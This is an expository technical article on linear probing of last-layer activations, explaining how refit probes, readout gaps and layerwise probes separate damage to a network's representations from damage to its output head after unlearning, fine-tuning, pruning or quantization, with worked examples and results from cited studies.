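# Linear probes on last-layer activations: telling damage to a model's internal representations from damage to its output

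## What does the test separate, and why is output accuracy not enough?

Linear probing of last-layer activations helps identify what kind of damage caused a fall in a neural network's accuracy. The experimenter leaves the network unchanged, trains a new linear classifier on the numbers the network computes just before its final step, and compares the classifier's accuracy with the network's own. If both are low, the network no longer computes the information needed for the answer, at least not in a form that a simple classifier can use. If only the network's own accuracy is low, that information is still present, but the final step fails to produce the right answer from it.

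The test is useful after an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a trained model or its internal activity. Common interventions are fine-tuning (further training on new data), unlearning (an attempt to remove particular knowledge), steering (adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs), ablation (switching off a component), pruning (deleting weights) and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits). All of them can lower accuracy, but we can't tell from accuracy alone what has changed inside the model.

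Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied an unlearning method that trains an image classifier on random labels for one class of images. The network's accuracy on that class fell from 93.98 percent to 0.00. They then trained a new linear classifier on the damaged network's last-layer activations, and it got 92.49 percent of the class right. The class was still about as easy to pick out as before, even though the network's output accuracy was what one would expect if no trace of the class remained.

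### Features and head

An image classifier has two parts. The first, the *feature extractor*, contains almost all of the network's layers and turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), the *last-layer activations*. These are also called features, the penultimate representation or the final hidden representation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) uses "representations" and "activations" interchangeably, as does most of the field.

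What remains is the *output head*, a matrix W and a vector b that turn the activations into one score per class:

scores = W h(x) + b

The score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations, using that class's own weights, plus a constant called the bias. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, h(x) has 2,048 entries, so the head's weights for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset form a matrix with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns.

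*Output accuracy* is the share of test items the network answers correctly. It depends on both the internal representations and the output head, and Gao and colleagues point out that an error may come from either. The head alone can cause a total failure. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced accuracy on a class to zero by lowering that class's bias and changing nothing else.

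### Shuffled features

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) isolates the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose an intervention only permutes the entries of h(x), in the same way for every input, and leaves the head unchanged. All the numbers are still present, but the head now multiplies each one by a weight meant for another.

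A toy network with three activations and three classes is enough to show the effect. Its head uses the first activation as the score for "cat", the second as the score for "dog" and the third as the score for "ship". The shuffle moves the last activation to the front. For comparison, the final column of the table shows a different intervention, which replaces each of the first two activations with their average.

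| | Before | After shuffling | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for a cat | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 5, 1) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Activations for a dog | (1, 5, 0) | (0, 1, 5) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Activations for a ship | (0, 1, 5) | (5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 5) |
| Right answers with the existing head | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Right answers with the best new head | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

After the shuffle, the network classifies the cat as a dog, the dog as a ship and the ship as a cat. A new head that takes the cat score from the second activation, the dog score from the third and the ship score from the first restores the exact original scores. A similar repair works for any network. If P is the permutation matrix, applying the head WPᵀ to the shuffled activations Ph gives WPᵀPh = Wh, because Pᵀ reverses the permutation. The same argument covers any invertible linear change A of the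 activations, with WA⁻¹ as the repaired head.

Averaging permanently removes the distinction between the cat and the dog. Their activations are now identical, so every head, linear or not, must give them the same label and get one of them wrong. The shuffle removed no distinctions, yet output accuracy is lower after the shuffle than after the averaging. Ranking the two interventions by output accuracy would therefore put their damage to the representations in the wrong order.

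Unchanged output accuracy doesn't prove that the features are unchanged either, because activations can change without affecting the answers. A head with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns has at least 1,048 independent directions in which h(x) can move while every score stays the same. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyzes this case for pairs of models that share a head. If their activations differ only in such directions, their predictions agree on every input. But one training step on a new example adds a multiple of that example's activations to the head, and a previously hidden difference will now affect the scores unless it is also orthogonal to those activations. When the activations vary in enough directions, no difference can stay hidden through every such update.

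### What the difference is worth

A new head or a little retraining is enough to repair a mismatch between features and head. If a distinction has vanished from h(x), no head can recover it, and the earlier layers have to relearn it from data. A mismatch is therefore easier to fix when the goal is to restore a lost ability, but it is the worse result when the goal was to remove dangerous or private material, because anyone with the weights can make the repair.

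Such repair occurs in language models. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose performance on an old task collapsed within 150 steps of training on a new one. Attempts to recover the old task at successive points in those 150 steps brought accuracy back to nearly 100 percent, and an attempt at the end of the new training brought it back to 96 percent. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which brief fine-tuning restored what an unlearning method had suppressed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased concepts re-emerged after training on examples unrelated to them.

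The diagnosis can also change with time. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on new facts and saw its recall of some old facts collapse, partly return although the old facts never reappeared, and then slowly and permanently decline. They conclude that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) took models trained on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that avoided some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using those rules in their output, but their internal representations of the rules began to decay only after orders of magnitude more steps. An intervention that has so far left the features intact may therefore destroy them if it continues.

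### Fitting a new classifier

Telling the two kinds of damage apart requires examining h(x) without using the existing head. The usual method is to train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier, on the activations of a *frozen* network (one whose weights are kept fixed). The experimenter runs labelled examples through the network, records h(x) for each, and fits a new matrix and bias vector that predict the label from the recorded numbers. The *probe accuracy* is the probe's accuracy on labelled examples held out of the fitting, because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can memorize its training examples without finding any general pattern.

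The probe should be linear because a very complicated function from activations to labels could do the hard part of the computation itself, so its success may reveal little about the network (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*). A more direct reason applies at the last layer, where a linear probe has the same form as the head of an image classifier. When the labels are the network's own classes, a successful probe is therefore a working head. The 92 percent in the opening example is the measured accuracy of such a head, not an estimate of what a better one might achieve.

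Some of a probe's accuracy comes from its own training, because it learns from labels. Gao and colleagues also probed a network whose training data had contained no images of the class in question, and the probe still reached 77 percent accuracy because features learned for other classes helped it considerably. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the activations are sufficient to separate the class, but not that the network has kept what it once learned about it.

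### Language models

A language model has the same two parts, but it produces an answer one token at a time. Its classes are *tokens*, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. In the last step, as Ferrando and colleagues describe it, the model multiplies the final hidden vector at the current position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation. Most current models also normalize the vector, which rescales it, just before multiplying it by the matrix. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the two operations together as W_U LN(h), where LN is the normalization and W_U the unembedding matrix, and treats the pair as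 the model's final readout.

The head of a language model is large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a hidden vector of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for both models, so each head has about 579 million weights. A probe on the same vector can be much smaller, because it needs only two outputs to classify a statement as true or false.

A gap between output accuracy and probe accuracy is harder to interpret in a language model than in an image classifier. In an image classifier, the two accuracies come from two linear maps applied to the same vector, so any gap comes from the head. A language model's answer may span many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, and a scoring rule then has to find the answer in the text. A probe only predicts a label from the activations at one chosen position. When the probe succeeds and the written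 answer is wrong, the fault may lie in the head, but it may equally lie in an early token that changed the text after it, or in a format that the scoring rule does not accept.

### Origins of the method

Researchers trained classifiers on networks' internal representations before using them to diagnose damage. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the method to image networks and named the classifiers "probes". They fitted probes at many layers and compared them to thermometers placed at different points, which take readings without influencing the model.

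A linear probe measures how much of the information in a layer is in a form that a linear classifier can use. This explains why probes can improve with depth even though, by the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. In ResNet-50, probe error fell almost steadily, from 99 percent on the raw image to 31 percent after the last block. Alain and Bengio attribute this to the difference between having information and having it in usable form. For example, the raw bytes of a photograph contain the information that it shows a lion, but a person reading the bytes could not easily tell. When probe accuracy falls after an intervention, the information may be gone from the activations, or it may still be there but too tangled for a linear classifier to separate. Earlier layers may also still hold it.

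Researchers in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from images without labels, then made the probe a standard measure. Such a network has no head for the classes of interest, so it has no output accuracy to report. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) followed the already widely used protocol of freezing the network, training a linear classifier on top, and taking the classifier's test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation. Their method reached 76.5 percent on ImageNet under this protocol, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout. The protocol remains in use, for instance in *DINOv3* (2025), a large self-supervised image model.

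Davari and colleagues applied the same protocol to one network before and after it learned a new task. Each time, they trained the best linear classifier they could for the old task on the network's current activations. They call the drop in accuracy from the first classifier to the second *representation forgetting*. In many of their benchmarks, it was far smaller than the drop in the network's own accuracy on the old task.

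## How is the test run, and how are its results read?

The full test measures the network's own accuracy as well as the accuracy of the two probes used to measure representation forgetting. This gives four numbers: output accuracy before and after the intervention (O₀ and O₁) and probe accuracy before and after (P₀ and P₁).

1. Choose a set of labelled items, and split it into a fitting set and a held-out set.
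2. Score the original model's own answers on the held-out items (O₀), then the changed model's (O₁).
3. Run both models on all the items and record the last-layer activations.
4. Train one linear probe on the original model's activations for the fitting set and another on the changed model's, with the same items, labels, training budget and search over settings.
5. Score both probes on the held-out items (P₀ and P₁).

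The probe for the changed model is called a *refit* probe because it is trained on that model's own activations. Carrying the original probe over unchanged can give a much lower score. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), after a language model was further trained on coding, the carried-over probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refit probe's fell only to 0.792.

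### Keeping everything else the same

The model should be the only thing that changes between the two measurements. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained networks on 19 tasks in a row, each with five classes of images. When they tested a task, the network chose only among that task's five classes. If it had chosen among all the classes so far, every new task would have made the test harder, and accuracy could have fallen for that reason alone.

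How to read a score also depends on the probe's training data. Gao and colleagues trained their probes on all the classes, including the one they had tried to remove. Luo and colleagues trained theirs only on text that followed the surviving grammar rules, then tested them on text that used the deleted rules. A high score on this version requires the model to represent deleted and surviving rules in the same way, which the standard test doesn't require. A low score may therefore just mean that the deleted rules' representations have changed form.

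For language models, the scoring rule has to stay fixed too, because the measured damage can depend on it. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 752 million weights, into one whose linear layers use only three weight values. They tested both versions on MMLU, a four-choice exam in academic subjects. When they scored the letter each model gave, accuracy fell from 44.72 to 22.97 percent, but the converted model had answered "A" to 98.6 percent of the questions. When they instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each candidate answer, the original model scored 27.0 percent and the converted one 27.3.

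Probe results aren't always on the same scale as output accuracy. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a language model's training data to its answers, appends a right or a wrong answer to each question and trains a probe to tell which it is. It reports the average probability that the probe gives to right answers. This measures retention without relying on the model's own answers, but subtracting output accuracy from it isn't meaningful, because the tasks and units differ.

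### Which activations to record

In an image classifier, the right activations to probe are the vector that enters the head. A language model computes one vector per token and normalizes it before the head, so the experimenter has to choose which token's vector to probe and whether to take it before or after normalization.

The token scores are a linear function of the normalized vector, but not of the vector before normalization. The models in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), for example, use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by a measure of its size. Dividing all the scores for an input by the same positive number doesn't change which token scores highest. But if a probe is trained on unnormalized vectors, long vectors influence the fit more than short ones. Recording the activations after normalization avoids this problem, because the probe then gets the same input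 as the head.

It isn't always obvious whether software returns the last hidden states from before or after the final normalization. In the forum post *Last layer hidden state*, a user of the Transformers library asked which it returned for GPT-2. The documentation of Modular, a software company, lists hidden states and normalized hidden states as separate options. A simple check is to multiply the recorded vector by the unembedding matrix. If the result matches the model's own token scores, the vector comes from after the normalization.

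The choice of token depends on the probe's purpose. A probe meant for comparison with the head should read the vector at the position just before the answer, because the head computes the answer's first token from that vector. Other studies probe the position where the information should first be available. Luo and colleagues' linear probes used the last token of the phrase that the label describes, because no earlier position can contain information about the whole phrase. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used the end of each step in a model's written reasoning. These positions are good places to look for the information, but a gap between probe and output there can't be attributed to the head alone, because the model computes its answer from a different vector.

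### Training the probe

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* defines the ideal probe for a network f, with inputs X and labels Y, as

W* = argmin_W L(W f(X), Y)

This is the weight matrix that minimizes the training loss L while f stays fixed. The usual loss is softmax cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the right label a low probability. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear classifier with this loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum. Training can still stop too early, and there is no standard number of passes through the data. Hess and colleagues trained each probe for 100 passes, and Davari and colleagues used 20 in most of their experiments.

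Training settings that work for a probe on the original model may fail on the changed one. If an intervention makes the activations a hundred times smaller, for instance, the same learning rate may be far too low. Luo et al. and *LUMOS* both *standardize* the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts both models' activations on a common scale and, as long as every coordinate varies, doesn't change which distinctions a linear classifier can make.

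Since the network is frozen, the experimenter can compute the activations once and save them. Alain and Bengio processed about 100 images a second when they ran ResNet-50 each time, and 6,000 a second when they read stored activations from disk. The probe code is also worth testing on data where the right result is known. Malik and colleagues tested theirs on synthetic activations. Their probe reached 100 percent accuracy when they encoded the answer linearly, and roughly chance when they left it out.

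### Splitting the drop in two

The *readout gap* is probe accuracy minus output accuracy on the same items, P − O. Output accuracy is therefore probe accuracy minus the readout gap, both before and after the intervention. Subtracting the later equation from the earlier one gives

O₀ − O₁ = (P₀ − P₁) + [(P₁ − O₁) − (P₀ − O₀)]

The drop in output accuracy equals the drop in probe accuracy plus the growth of the readout gap. The table applies this to three invented cases, with all figures in percentage points.

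| Invented case | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Output drop | Probe drop | Growth of readout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly output damage | 90 → 40 | 91 → 88 | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Mostly representation damage | 90 → 40 | 91 → 45 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Badly trained probe | 90 → 88 | 91 → 70 | 2 | 21 | −19 |

The cases with a 50-point drop look identical from the model's output alone. A new head would bring the changed model in the top row back to about 88 percent, but it would add only five points in the middle row.

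Malik and colleagues' language model is a real example of damage mostly to the representations. Its accuracy by letter fell by 21.75 points. The accuracy of a probe on the final layer fell by 17.08 points, from 43.76 to 26.68 percent, and the readout gap grew by the remaining 4.67. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the probe lost almost all of its advantage over chance. The growth of the gap isn't good evidence of hidden knowledge. Nearly half of it exists only because a model that almost always answers "A" happened to score two points below chance.

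In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) used similar accounting for an image network that learned ten tasks in turn. They counted the loss that remained with a newly trained readout as forgetting, and the difference between the new readout and the original one as misalignment. Their measure of misalignment is P₁ − O₁, without subtracting the gap that existed at the start. Subtracting that gap makes little difference when the original head was well trained. In Gao and colleagues' original ten-class network, for example, the head scored 93.98 percent and the probe 94.02. The subtraction can make a large difference in a language model. Malik and colleagues' original model, if scored by answer text, would have a readout gap of almost 17 points before any intervention.

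The identity holds for any four numbers, so it can't show how much of the drop each kind of damage caused. Suppose an intervention destroys the features of a ten-class network and also scrambles its head, so that output accuracy and probe accuracy both fall from about 90 percent to 10. The probe drop equals the entire output drop, but the network would still fail if someone restored the original features and left the head scrambled. Once the information is gone from the activations, the test can't detect damage to the head.

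Each part of the sum can also have several sources. Anthes and colleagues undid about half of the misalignment using only a rotation, a shift and a uniform rescaling of the activations. The rest involved changes to the shape of the representation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from *fading*, in which the vector that represents a feature shrinks, and from *overlap*, in which features come to share directions. If fading or overlap lowers the accuracy of a refit probe, it adds to the probe drop, and the four numbers can't be used to tell which of the two occurred.

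### A probe should not score below the model's own head

In the bottom row of the table, the model's own head still gets 88 percent of the items right. The head is a linear classifier on the last-layer activations, so the best such classifier must get at least 88 percent. The probe gets only 70 percent, so it missed a better solution, and its score doesn't show whether the representations are damaged. The identity therefore can't be read in this row as showing serious damage to the representations, almost exactly offset by a better readout.

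Likely causes are too little training, a poor learning rate, too few training examples, or activations taken from the wrong token or the wrong side of the normalization. One remedy is to start the probe from the head's weights, so training begins at the head's accuracy, and to keep the version that does best on a separate validation set.

Small shortfalls are normal, because a probe learns from a limited sample and minimizes a loss rather than the number of errors. In Gao and colleagues' original networks, the probe was 0.08 points behind the head on the retained classes of a 100-class dataset. Malik and colleagues' probe, which learned from 8,000 examples, was about one point behind the original model.

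The rule applies only when the head and the probe choose among the same options. One exception is a network that Gao and colleagues trained without any images of one class. On the other nine classes, its head scored 94.74 percent and the probe 90.49 percent. The probe had learned all ten classes, so it could mistake other images for the missing class, but the head never chose that class. Across all ten classes, the probe averaged 89.2 percent and the head 85.3 percent. Another exception is a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It may do much of the computation after the position where the probe reads, so its answers can be more accurate than the probe's even if the probe was trained correctly.

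### What each result means

If the probes pass this check, the test has four possible outcomes. Whether a difference is large enough to count is a statistical question.

| Outcome | Probe drop | Growth of readout gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Small | Small | The labels are about as easy to read from the last layer as before, and the model's own answers are about as accurate. |
| Output damage | Small | Large | The labels are still linearly readable. A new head can restore most of the lost accuracy. |
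| Representation damage | Large | Small | A new linear head can restore little. The existing head may be damaged as well. |
| Both | Large | Large | A new head can raise accuracy to P₁, but no further. |

These conclusions apply only to the chosen labels and items. After damage, a network may still hold enough information to distinguish cats from dogs but not enough to distinguish one breed from another.

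When the result is output damage, the experimenter can confirm it by training the existing head further and checking whether accuracy recovers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) studies federated averaging, in which several clients train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages the weights. When the clients' data were very different, one averaged network classified 43 percent of test images correctly but none of the cats or deer. Linear probes did substantially better than the averaged networks' own heads. Training only the existing head further, on 20 images per class, restored part of the lost accuracy. The probes were trained on the full training set, so they measure how much accuracy a new head can reach, while the retraining measures how much of it a few examples can recover.

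### Finding the damaged layer

A drop in probe accuracy at the last layer doesn't show where the damage began. Each layer builds on the ones before it, so a fault in any layer can lower P₁. To narrow this down, the experimenter can fit before-and-after probes at every layer.

Davari and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet that learned to classify five kinds of image and then five others. The network's own accuracy on the first five fell from about 85 percent to 63.64 percent.

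| Block | Probe before (%) | Probe after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.54 | 64.62 | +1.08 |
| 2 | 68.24 | 69.50 | +1.26 |
| 3 | 71.62 | 71.34 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 77.64 | 76.52 | −1.12 |
| 5 | 80.06 | 78.98 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 85.82 | 80.10 | −5.72 |

The loss in probe accuracy is concentrated in the last block. Before the new task, probe accuracy was almost six points higher in that block than in the one before it, but afterwards it was only about one point higher. Even in the last block, probe accuracy fell by less than six points, while the network's own accuracy fell by roughly 21, so most of the network's drop was output damage. In a VGG network, an older design, the loss began earlier, with probe accuracy falling by 2.90 points in the third block and 6.06 in the fourth.

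Activations can evidently change a great deal and still separate the classes almost as well, so measuring the change would have given a different result from the probe. Centered kernel alignment, a common similarity index, is 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scale. An earlier study of the same setup found a value of only 0.31 in the fifth block, where the probe lost about one point.

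An early layer can be damaged even when its probe results are good. It may compute a detail that a linear classifier can't use at that depth but that later layers need. Losing that detail would leave the early probes' accuracy unchanged and lower the accuracy of later ones. Some early layers in the Inception v3 image network output millions of numbers, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 of them. This sampling favors layers that output fewer numbers, so comparing different layers is less reliable than comparing the same layer before and after the suspected damage.

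Some studies report only the best layer. *LUMOS* chooses it on a development set and then scores it on separate test items. Luo and colleagues report the highest test accuracy at any layer, to detect a representation that survived anywhere in the network. A low maximum is more convincing than a low score from a single layer, because no other layer scored higher. A high maximum is weaker evidence, since the best of many scores is partly luck. It is also weak evidence about the head if the best layer isn't the last one.

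### Simpler classifiers as a cross-check

Two simpler classifiers can show whether a result depends on how the probe was trained. The first, a *nearest-class-mean* classifier, averages the activations of each class and assigns a new item to the class with the closest average. It needs no training and few labels; Davari and colleagues built one from five images per class. It is also linear, because the squared distance from an activation h to a class mean μ is ‖h‖² − 2μ·h + ‖μ‖², and ‖h‖² is the same for every class. The closest mean is therefore the one with the highest value of μ·h − ‖μ‖²/2, which is a linear score with weights μ and bias −‖μ‖²/2. A well-trained probe should therefore do at least about as well overall, for the same reason that it should match the head.

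The nearest-class-mean classifier was as accurate as the head and the probe on Gao and colleagues' original ten-class network. After unlearning with random labels, it still classified 80.25 percent of the targeted class's images correctly, compared with 92.49 percent for the probe. It is less accurate because it can't give less weight to uninformative directions, but its result supports the same conclusion, that images of that class still cluster together.

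A *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier finds the k stored examples whose activations are closest to those of a new item and assigns the item their most common label. Hess and colleagues used it with k = 20 and got results similar to their linear probes'. Because this method isn't linear, it can recognize a class that forms several separate clusters. If it does well where the probe does badly, the information is still in the activations, and either no linear classifier can extract it or the probe's training has failed.

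## How can the output fail while the last-layer activations stay intact?

For a single class k, an image classifier's head computes the score

z_k = w_k·h + b_k

where h is short for h(x), w_k is the class's row of W, or its weight vector, and b_k is its bias. If h stays the same, only a change in the weights or biases can make a right answer wrong. A language model can also lose the right answer after computing the scores, while it turns them into text.

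### Lowering one class's bias

The bias is the simplest part of the head to change. Zheng and colleagues call their edit BiasShift. It subtracts a positive constant β from the bias of the class c that they want the network to forget, so the new score is

z′_c = w_c·h + b_c − β = z_c − β

The score for class c falls by β for every image. An image of that class gets a different label when β exceeds the class's original lead over the runner-up. If β is larger than the largest such lead in the test set, accuracy on class c is zero. Accuracy on the other classes doesn't fall, because their scores haven't changed. Some images that the network had mistaken for class c may now get the right label.

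Zheng and colleagues applied the edit to ResNet-18 networks trained on three standard datasets, with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

| Dataset | β | Accuracy on the targeted class (%) | Accuracy on the other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 93.20 → 0.00 | 95.53 → 96.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 76.00 → 0.00 | 76.49 → 76.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 52.0 → 0.00 | 65.18 → 65.26 |

On CIFAR-10, the edit took less than a hundred-thousandth of the time it took to retrain without the class. A probe refit after the edit would get the same activations as before, so its accuracy wouldn't change, and the readout gap would grow by the full drop in output accuracy. Adding β back to the bias restores the original network.

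Ordinary training can lower a bias too. For the cross-entropy loss L, the gradient for the bias of class k is

∂L/∂b_k = p_k − 1 if k is the right label, and p_k otherwise

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. Gradient descent moves the bias in the opposite direction, so each training image raises the bias of its own class and lowers all the others. If the training data contain no images of class c, its bias falls at every step, by p_c times the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues removed three classes from CIFAR-10 and found unusually low biases for them, both in a network fine-tuned on the remaining classes and in one trained on those classes from scratch. The fall slows as p_c approaches zero, and weight decay or a different optimizer can alter it.

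A very low bias reveals which class someone tried to remove, but ordinary-looking biases don't show that the features are gone. Zheng and colleagues also designed two unlearning methods that train only the head and keep the biases closer together. On CIFAR-10, both methods still brought accuracy on the targeted class to zero and left the feature extractor unchanged.

### Turning a class's weight vector

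The weights alone can cause the same failure. The geometry is easiest to follow in a network that has undergone *neural collapse*, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears late in training, when a classifier makes almost no errors on its training images. As Gao and colleagues summarize it, the last-layer activations of each class cluster tightly around their class mean. The class means are equally far from their common center and as far apart from one another as possible. Each class's weight vector points in the direction from that center to the class mean, and the head gives the same answers as a nearest-class-mean classifier.

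Suppose there are K classes and the centered means μ₁, …, μ_K have length 1. Then μ_i·μ_j = −1/(K − 1) for any two different classes, so an image of one class gets a slightly negative score for every other class.

Proposition 1 of Gao and colleagues describes what gradient-ascent unlearning does to the head of such a network. This method adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forgotten class k while keeping the loss on the other classes low. The proposition assumes that the head has no biases and that the class means stay where they are. Up to scale, the optimal weights are then

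w_k = −r μ_k
w_i = s μ_i + t μ_k for every other class i

where r, s and t lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weight vector now points directly away from its own mean, and the other weight vectors have tilted toward that mean.

An image of class k has activations μ_k, so its score for its own class is −r. To prove that the network misclassifies it, Gao and colleagues compare the angles between the activations and the weight vectors. The angle for class k is 180 degrees, the largest possible. A real network picks the class with the highest score, not the smallest angle, but it still misclassifies the image. For any image, the gradients of the loss with respect to the scores sum to zero across classes. Gao and colleagues analyze an optimum with a penalty on squared weights, where this makes the weight vectors sum to zero. Each image's scores then also sum to zero, and since the score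 for class k is negative, some other class must have a positive one.

In a small example of this effect, three classes have means 120 degrees apart, and r = 0.4, s = 0.8 and t = 0.6. Before unlearning, every image scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

| Image | Score for the forgotten class | Score for class A | Score for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten class | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
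| Class A | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Class B | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

Images of classes A and B still get the right label here, but the proposition doesn't guarantee this. Turning w_k away from μ_k raises the forgotten class's score on images of the other classes. With r = 0.9, s = 0.5 and t = 0.7, which the proposition also allows, an image of class A would score 0.45 for the forgotten class and 0.15 for its own. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether images of the other classes still get the right label.

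Gao and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods in two ways, updating either the whole network or only its head. The table lists percent accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones. The original networks scored about 94 percent on both groups of classes in CIFAR-10 and about 75 percent in CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class, whole network | CIFAR-10, 1 class, head only | CIFAR-100, 10 classes, whole network | CIFAR-100, 10 classes, head only |
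|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retained classes | 94.26 / 47.67 | 93.20 / 0.00 | 74.53 / 64.96 | 73.51 / 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent) | 92.85 / 0.00 | 93.08 / 0.00 | 70.80 / 0.28 | 66.85 / 0.00 |
| Random labels | 92.93 / 0.00 | 93.39 / 0.00 | 72.19 / 0.00 | 74.09 / 2.32 |
| SalUn (updates only the most relevant weights) | 93.19 / 0.00 | 93.38 / 0.00 | 72.92 / 0.06 | 73.98 / 4.18 |
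| SCRUB (distillation from the original network) | 91.37 / 0.00 | 93.12 / 0.00 | 74.56 / 0.32 | 74.01 / 0.00 |
| UNSIR (damaging noise, then repair) | 91.84 / 0.48 | 94.48 / 0.00 | 73.58 / 14.58 | 74.27 / 0.52 |
| SVD (removes directions, no training) | 92.02 / 0.00 | 93.53 / 0.01 | 73.10 / 55.56 | 74.13 / 50.56 |

By these output measures, changing only the head usually worked as well as changing the whole network, and sometimes better. When every layer was fine-tuned on the retained CIFAR-10 classes, the network still recognized almost half of the images it was meant to forget, but it recognized none when only the head was fine-tuned. The main exception was NegGrad+ on ten classes, where head-only training lowered retained accuracy by about four points more than training the whole network did, and results varied widely between runs.

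The experiment shows that changing the head alone can produce the output scores that people take as evidence of forgetting, but not that methods which train every layer leave the features unchanged. In the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, Gao and colleagues found that the forgotten class's weight vector had moved away from its class mean, while the other classes' vectors stayed aligned with theirs. Measuring how much information the features had kept still required refit probes.

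### Directions the output head ignores

Information can also be present in h without affecting the output, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that v is a vector for which Wv = λ**1**, meaning that every class or token gets the same number λ. Then for any amount a,

W(h + a v) + b = Wh + b + aλ**1**

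and the output probabilities are the same as for h alone. A network could set a to 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe could then read the label perfectly, although it would have no effect on the output.

An intervention can make the head ignore a direction v in the last-layer activations by changing only the head's weight matrix W, which leaves the activations intact. If v has length 1, replacing W with W(I − vvᵀ) does this, because (I − vvᵀ)v = 0.

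Image classifiers with more last-layer activations than classes, such as ResNet-50, already have many directions along which the activations can change without changing the output probabilities. Such directions are much rarer in language models, which usually have far more tokens in their vocabulary than activations. A head with 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns can have at most one, apart from its multiples, unless some columns are linear combinations of others. Information in a language model is therefore more likely to lie along a direction that barely affects the output than along one that has no effect.

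Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, call a unit vector v *ε-insensitive* if all the entries of Wv lie within ε of some common number. One of their lemmas implies that moving h a distance a along v changes the output distribution by at most ½(aε)² nats of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. If ε is 0.01 and a is 5, the limit is 0.00125 nats, which is negligible.

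Their Theorem 1 tries to turn this into a general result about information. Let S be the sensitive content, such as the right answer to a question, and C the context, which consists of the prompt and any tokens written so far. R is the hidden vector that enters the head and Z is the next token. The theorem splits the hidden vector into

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average hidden vector, μ_S is the average position along v for content S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. The theorem assumes that ζ and ξ are independent of C and S, and that ζ is normally distributed with variance τ². Its two bounds are

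I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)
I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. N is entropy power, which increases as the values of μ_S spread out. The lower bound depends on the layers before the head, and the upper bound depends on the head through ε. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that a head can reduce output leakage to zero while the hidden vector retains any amount of sensitive information.

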